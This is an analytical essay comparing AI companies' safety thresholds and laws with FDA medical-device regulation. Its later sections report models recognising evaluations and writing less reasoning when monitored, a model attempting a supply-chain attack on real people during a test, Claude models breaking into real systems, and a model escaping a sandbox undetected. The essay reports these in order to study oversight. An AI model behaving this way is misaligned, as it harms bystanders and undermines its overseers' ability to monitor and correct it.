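Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company said in May 2026 that it was still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. The last entry in the table's bottom row comes from a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

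| Company | Name of thresholds | What crossing one leads to | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability or usage thresholds | Planned safeguards, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | High and Critical capability | Safeguards before release (High) and during development (Critical) | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
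| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Further safeguards and review | An internal governance body, which must approve a safety case before broad release |

Most of these thresholds are set in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons is met when a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use them. OpenAI defines High capability as something that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as something that could open unprecedented new ones. It won't release a model with High capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Two careful people could read the same test results and disagree about whether the help was significant or the risks were sufficiently small.

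The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the latest update improves the framework, which still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. The same criticism applies to OpenAI's decisions about its own thresholds. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI made that judgement itself, but it was a cautious one. When a threshold triggers safeguards, the careful choice is to treat it as crossed until the evidence rules that out, just as a device counts as failing until its test shows otherwise.

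### One threshold in detail: AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusual because it includes a number. It addresses the concern that AI could do so much of the work of improving AI that every other danger would develop faster than people could prepare for it.

A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

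Progress doubles when one year brings as much progress as two normal years. In Anthropic's example, companies normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, a ninefold gain. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9, so doubled progress means an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold.

The definition has changed repeatedly. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that an earlier version of the threshold had been reached, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It rewrote the policy that month, clarified in April that doubling referred to AI progress, not researchers' productivity, and revised the threshold again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays steady. The chief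 executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

Anthropic also gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to a private version of the August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) goes further. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the private report. The table also draws on *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that compares Anthropic's filings for its public share sale.

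| Date in 2026 | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, risk report | AI progress has sped up by less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic, share filing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | The models of 15 July had plausibly crossed it |
| 6 November | Cotra | It looks already crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic, system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
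| 10 November | Anthropic, share filing | The threshold is met, on the basis of expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private report's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would be a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for a full doubling. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July, so the disagreement was fairly narrow. But it shows that a numerical threshold still requires judgement when there is no agreed way to measure the quantity.

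The November determination is even harder to check, because it rests on forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models. Using forecasts does have an advantage, because a company that waited for measured results would learn that research had sped up only after it happened.

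Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy lists measures the company plans to take, including logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats. It also requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. It isn't clear that this requirement applies yet, because Anthropic's determination was about its rate of progress, and a day earlier it had judged that its newest model had not crossed the threshold.

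The terms of outside review have also varied. Anthropic could veto publication of an October review of the misalignment section, or redact any part of the review, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy lets the company pause whenever it sees fit, but requires a delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

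### When a rival releases a riskier model

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was stricter than its current one. The company committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, its commitments to delay have depended on what other companies do.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
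|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and clearly no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed the rivals' reduction of risk, with delays if needed |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

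The table has no row for a rival with an equally capable model and weak safeguards. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments don't cover, but it doesn't promise to. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar risks, it has to compare its safeguards with theirs in the risk report, and the board and the trust must approve.

OpenAI has a similar clause. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. When it announced the change, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Google DeepMind makes a milder point in its framework, that its security measures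 bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them.

Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their influence and their ability to do safety research. A second unguarded chatbot also adds little danger if a rival's already helps everyone who wants to build a weapon. But once both are on the market, each company can cite the other's product to justify its own, and neither has much reason to restore its safeguards. The clauses also require a company to judge a rival's safeguards from outside, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation applies.

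### The EU Code and its reference models

In the European Union, developers choose their own criteria too, but a regulator can see them. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. According to the European Commission, the chapter is voluntary and concerns only the few providers whose models pose what the law calls systemic risk.

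For each such risk, the developer sets acceptance criteria, for which the Code doesn't supply any values. The criteria are normally a series of tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer explains why it considers the risk at a given tier acceptable, adds a safety margin for errors in its assessment, and goes ahead only if the model meets the criteria.

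A developer can do less work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which has a role like that of a predicate in a 510(k). The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk. A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

- it was on the market before the Code's publication, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office;
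- the developer of the new model knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes when both models come from the same company;
- there is no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

- the developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk;
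- it has no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk by more than a negligible amount.

Lower scores are safer on these benchmarks because they measure dangerous abilities. If the reference model solves 42% of a set of problems about growing viruses, a new model that solves 40% meets the benchmark condition. A model that solves 44% might also meet it if the developer can argue that the two-point difference isn't meaningful, but one that solves 55% almost certainly doesn't.

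A model that qualifies doesn't need an independent outside evaluation for that risk. The Code requires one for other models unless the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer of a qualifying model may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### State laws require a threshold but don't set one

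California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the purpose is greater transparency. These developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company.

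Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. But the law doesn't set a limit on how likely such an incident can be, or specify what a model must be able to do before its developer has to act.

The governor of New York signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have given courts a standard, though a vague one, for judging a developer's decision. The final law instead copies its framework requirements from California's law (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). New York has opened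 registration for developers, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law.

Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, which includes failing to follow its own published framework. This makes a voluntary threshold partly enforceable, but the developer can still change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework that applies under the law may also not be the company's best-known one. Anthropic handles SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the EU Code. If a company's legal framework allowed it to relax its safeguards after a competitor's release, the company could do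 so and still comply with the framework.

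## Which device practices carry over to general-purpose AI?

Outside review, incident reporting and setting thresholds before testing all carry over reasonably well. Several other practices work only when a company has set up a general-purpose model for one task and a known group of users, as with a bank's chatbot that reports balances and blocks lost cards. Relying only on comparison with an earlier product is risky, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

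| Practice | What it needs | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed before testing | A measure and a value on record before the results | Yes |
| Outside review | Access, expertise and the power to refuse | Yes, if a law grants the power |
| Incident reports | A list of reportable events and someone who notices them | Yes, if the developer runs the model |
| Stated intended use | A defined task and group of users | Narrow deployments only |
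| Independent reference standard | A true answer obtained without the model | Narrow deployments only |
| Authorised change plan | Changes the developer can list in advance | Narrow deployments and some safeguards |
| Confidence bound | Independent trials that resemble real use | Narrow deployments, but not for very rare harms |
| Comparison with an earlier product | An earlier product that is known to be safe enough | Not on its own |
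| Recall | A way to reach every copy | Not for downloadable models |

### What carries over

A company can fix a threshold in advance for any test that produces a result, including expert testers' attempts to get dangerous biology answers out of a chatbot. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because they could miss new risks. A less drastic solution would be for a company to lodge each test and its threshold with an outside body before testing, and later add tests but not remove any. If the testers then got dangerous answers in 1.4% of attempts against a threshold of 1%, the failure would stay on record even if the company argued that 1.4% was safe. AI companies should also publish more than device makers do, since many device thresholds never become public.

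AI models already get some outside review, but it is weaker than FDA's review of medical devices. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review of Anthropic's misalignment claims solely on the company's internal risk report, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". FDA reviewers also work mainly from the manufacturer's own submission, but they can refuse clearance. There is no technical barrier to a government giving reviewers of AI models the same power. It would also have to hire people who can recognise a weak test, and FDA itself has had trouble keeping such staff.

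Incident reporting could work better for AI than for devices, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep a record of what the model did. FDA's database of device reports has no comparable record of the uses in which nothing went wrong. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company searched its records after Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. Anthropic found that one in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan and found no other cases as severe.

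However, Anthropic was searching its own records, partly with its own model, and one incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Conversation records also don't show what users did with the answers. Reporting rules would need to list specific events, such as unauthorised access to a computer, because "failure to perform as intended" means little for a model with no single intended use. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

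### What works only for narrow deployments

The bank can state an intended use for its chatbot and test that use thoroughly. It can take 1,000 stored questions about balances, look up the right answers in its accounts and set a threshold for the share the chatbot must get right. The accounts are an independent reference standard, since they don't depend on the chatbot or on anyone's opinion of its answers.

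The developer of the underlying model has no such list of questions. It could declare that the model is for writing, coding and research, but those uses are too broad to test, and people who want to build a weapon would ignore the declaration. Doctors also use devices for purposes the maker didn't intend, as FDA's warning about stroke software showed. But unplanned uses make up much of a general-purpose model's value, so a safety case has to cover them.

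The worst harms also lack a reference standard. Finding out whether a chatbot's instructions would help an amateur make a biological weapon would require letting an amateur try. Developers instead ask experts to grade the answers or test people on harmless tasks that need similar skills. Those are reasonable substitutes, but the experts may disagree about how much an answer helps, and no biopsy or laboratory result can settle the disagreement.

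The bank could also write a predetermined change control plan, which might cover adding a new type of account and testing the chatbot on questions about it. A developer often can't predict what new abilities a larger model will have, so it can't list them in such a plan. A plan could still cover updates to safeguards, for example by requiring a new filter to block at least 99% of a set of dangerous requests while refusing no more than 1% of ordinary biology questions.

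### Three million trials for one in a million

Showing that sensitivity is above 80% can take about a hundred cases. Showing that a harm almost never happens takes far more.

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

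Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. (The 368 cases in the navigation example come from a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end and gives about 3.7 ÷ n.)

| Claim: failures are rarer than | Trials needed, with no failures | Grading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
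| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 250,000 hours |

Grading the trials in the last row would take one full-time grader about 125 years. One failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million. Automated grading is cheaper, but a grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would still leave people 3,000 answers to check.

Even one failure in a million conversations may be too many. A chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day would fail 100 times a day at that rate. That might be tolerable if each failure gives someone a wrong bank balance, but not if it gives them usable help with a weapon.

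A safety case can reduce the number of trials by relying on more than one barrier. If the model gives a dangerous answer less than once in 1,000 requests, and a separate filter misses fewer than one dangerous answer in 1,000, the combined rate is below one in a million. Each barrier needs only 3,000 trials, or 6,000 in total, but the confidence that both bounds hold may then be as low as about 90%. The calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently. If requests in an obscure language tend to get past both, the filter might miss half of the dangerous answers that reach it, and the combined rate could reach one in 2,000. Testers therefore have to measure the filter on dangerous answers that the model actually gave.

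### Attackers do not pick questions at random

The 3 ÷ n rule works only if the test cases resemble those the product will handle in use. That is a fair assumption for bleeds, which occur regardless of the software's weak points. But people who want dangerous answers from a general-purpose AI look for its weak points, and once they find a wording that works, they can repeat it and share it.

Random trials, however many, cannot put an upper limit on how often a model fails against attackers. Suppose a developer tries three million randomly chosen requests without a failure, but one unusual wording gets past every safeguard. Ordinary users might never type it. An attacker who finds it succeeds every time, and so does everyone who reads the attacker's post about it. The failure rate among attackers then goes from nearly zero to 100% without any change to the model.

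A better test is to have skilled teams search for such a wording, but each team then counts as roughly one trial, however many requests it sends. If ten teams spend 100 hours each and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next similar team succeeds is 26%. Suppose the true chance is 5%. All ten teams would fail about 60% of the time, so the developer could easily conclude that the safeguards hold. If 100 equally skilled teams then attacked the released model independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be over 99%.

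An acceptance threshold for misuse could be stated as the effort misuse requires, for example that no team finds a reliable method within 500 hours. The developer would still need a plan for blocking a method once somebody finds one, and would have to repeat the test as attackers acquired better tools.

### Models that recognise tests

A bleed-finding program processes a scan the same way whether it comes from a test set or a patient, but a language model may pick up clues that it is being tested and behave differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

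In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

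If a model behaves better in tests than in use, more testing doesn't correct the measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests, and it recognises 96% of tests. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is then 0.04%. In 3,000 tests, the developer would expect to see about one case instead of 30. About 30% of the time the developer would see none, and the 3 ÷ n rule would then give an upper bound of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate.

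The 96% figure doesn't show that this is happening, because a model can consider whether it is in a test and decide that it isn't, or decide that it is and behave the same anyway. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that the effect on behaviour is what matters and that Anthropic has barely reported it. Anthropic did report that in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, internal signs linked Mythos 5.2's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure was 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But these figures don't show whether the choices made the models look safer, or by how much, so nobody outside the company can tell how far to discount a good result.

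Bad results need no such discount. In July 2026, during one of the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on, against real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

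Developers could run a new model on real tasks without letting its actions take effect, much like the shadow deployment FDA has suggested for generative devices. This would make it harder for the model to recognise a test, although a capable model may notice that its actions change nothing. The method suits everyday work better than rare emergencies.

Monitoring after release is the other obvious safeguard, but it has weakened too. In the institute's least protected simulated sandbox, an early version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier. The model refused to try in 64% of all runs, and the monitor checked only its actions, not its reasoning. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. A developer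 that relies on monitoring in its safety case should measure the share of bad actions its monitor catches, much as a maker of surgical navigation systems should measure how many errors surgeons catch.

### Does a reference model invite drift?

The EU Code of Practice lets a developer do less work if its model is about as safe as a reference model, which could cause the same drift that predicates cause in device clearance. Suppose the reference model solves 42% of a set of problems about growing viruses, and each successor solves two percentage points more than the last, which its developer argues is a minor gain. After five generations, the score has risen to 52%.

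The Code provides some protection against this. A reference model released after the Code must have been through the full risk assessment. If that excludes models that were themselves approved by comparison, every comparison is with a fully assessed model and no chain can form, but a chain can grow if developers can count a lighter assessment as full. Reference models released before the Code don't need the full assessment, which resembles FDA's treatment of devices sold before 1976.

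Commercial pressure makes drift more likely for general-purpose AI than for devices. Competition tends to make devices more accurate along a chain of predicates, whereas AI developers compete to make models more capable, and a model that is better at biology in general will probably be better at dangerous biology too. Each new model therefore tends to move closer to the limit unless its safeguards also improve.

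Comparing each new version with the original as well as the one before it, as FDA advises for change plans, would partly solve the problem. A regulator could also set a fixed ceiling, such as 50% on the virus problems, regardless of the reference model's score. The test used for that ceiling would have to stay secret and equally difficult over time.

### Can anyone recall a model?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every user at once, which is faster than a device recall. In the TruDi curette recall, Acclarent had to rely on hospitals to act on its letter.

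A model with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is much harder to withdraw. Anyone can copy the files, and the developer may not know who has them. If owners delete 99% of 10,000 copies, 100 remain, and each can be copied again. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one have no reason to switch. The same applies to a stolen model.

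For a downloadable model, safety therefore depends almost entirely on the decision made before release. FDA has considered accepting less testing of generative devices in return for close monitoring, but the developer of a downloadable model can't offer that trade because it can't see how people use the copies. It should also apply the acceptance threshold to a version whose safeguards testers have tried to remove, since users can retrain the model themselves. If a hosted chatbot meets the threshold because of its filter and account bans, that is little evidence that the same model would meet it when run on a user's own computer.

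### An FDA for AI?

People who propose an "FDA for AI" usually mean something stricter than the 510(k) route, which nearly all AI-enabled devices take. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, draws lessons from FDA for foundation models. It proposes applying FDA's principles for high-risk medical devices, according to Digital Watch's *Ada Lovelace institute publishes new report on applying FDA oversight Lessons*. Those devices generally need premarket approval. The AI Now Institute's *I. The Food and Drug Administration*, part of a longer report, concentrates on drugs, where FDA has great influence over industry. Under 510(k), makers usually propose their own thresholds, much as AI companies do now, so a regulator modelled on that route would change less than the phrase "FDA for AI" suggests.

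The AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024) summarises a discussion among experts on FDA, drugs and AI, who did not agree on everything. It concludes that FDA's approach translates best to applications, where a regulator can check whether a product does its job. Identifying every possible harm from a base model in advance may be impossible, and the memo suggests that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk may be a better guide for these models. It still recommends that developers document their base models, because the people who evaluate applications need that information.

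The memo's most useful point for thresholds is that FDA has the most power before sale, when a company needs its permission to earn money. That power drops sharply once a product is on the market, even though FDA can monitor products and seek recalls. Companies selling general-purpose AI need no such permission. Requiring it before sale would also miss some harms, since the Claude models broke into outside systems during testing rather than customer use.

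AI Now also argues that regulators should consider benefits alongside harms, whereas AI policy has concentrated on harm. Setting a threshold requires both, because nobody can judge how much risk is worth accepting without good evidence of what a model is for and how well it serves that purpose. The memo warns against copying the way FDA is funded, because the companies whose fees pay for reviews gain leverage over the agency.

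Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They examine approval regulation, in which a government requires a minimum amount of testing and grants a licence based partly or wholly on the results. They think it fits advanced AI poorly because the product is hard to define, the harms may be too uncertain to put probabilities on, risks can spread from one place to another, and many parties share the work of building and deploying a system. They conclude that simply copying FDA would be a mistake, and that governments should learn from other forms of AI regulation and from better tests.

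*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval regulation but also sets conditions. It makes three urgent recommendations and four more that governments should seriously pursue before applying approval rules to advanced models.

The disagreement is largely about whether to wait for better tests. If a regulator starts before it can measure the danger, it may approve unsafe models because they passed the wrong test, and the approval will reassure people. If it waits, companies will keep judging their own models. A sensible middle course would be to begin with the practices that already work (registered thresholds, outside review and incident reports) and require formal approval only where a test has been shown to predict harm. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement for the most serious risks for some time, so they would need the power to stop a release without a test result to support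 the decision.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a US law that comes closer to approval regulation than the company's own policy does. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles. The details in the table come from *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), and the length of the wait comes from *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

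| Principle | What it would require | Closest device practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | The 510(k) file and adverse event reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, and government power to block training, internal use or release | FDA review |
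| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside the company with access much like an employee's | Inspections, though these are occasional |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one | None |
| Pacing the frontier | Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | None |

The plan addresses two weaknesses of checking models at the point of sale. It covers models that a company uses only internally, and it puts evaluators where they could see whether a company changed a test after a bad result. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and it now waits 14 days after training a model before using that model for research on improving later ones. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

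The government could block a model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Applying that standard would require acceptance thresholds, which would face all the problems of rare harms, attackers and models that recognise tests. Licensed testers could also become too friendly with the companies that pay them, so deciding who pays the testers is as important as deciding who gets a licence.

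David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of testing and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. The cost argument has some force, since a $10 million evaluation would take 0.02% of annual revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue and 20% at one with $50 million.

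The plan is for frontier models, and a law could exempt small companies by revenue, as parts of California's law do. It is harder to decide what to do about a small company whose model is dangerous. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Exempting companies by size would protect competition, but it would also exempt some models that nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. Exempting companies whose models lack dangerous capabilities would fit the risk better, though somebody would have to pay for the tests that show who qualifies.

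Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a different objection to Amodei's earlier essay in September. Karpf agrees that the race between companies is dangerous but asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In the November essay, Amodei also says self-regulation is not enough, because one company that defects could put the public at risk. Anthropic could benefit from the law and still be right about the danger. A better test of the capture charge is whether the final law lets the leading companies write the thresholds, choose the testers or control their budgets.

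OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories should have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next capability threshold. So far, the companies have signed only a voluntary accord, at the White House in September. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.
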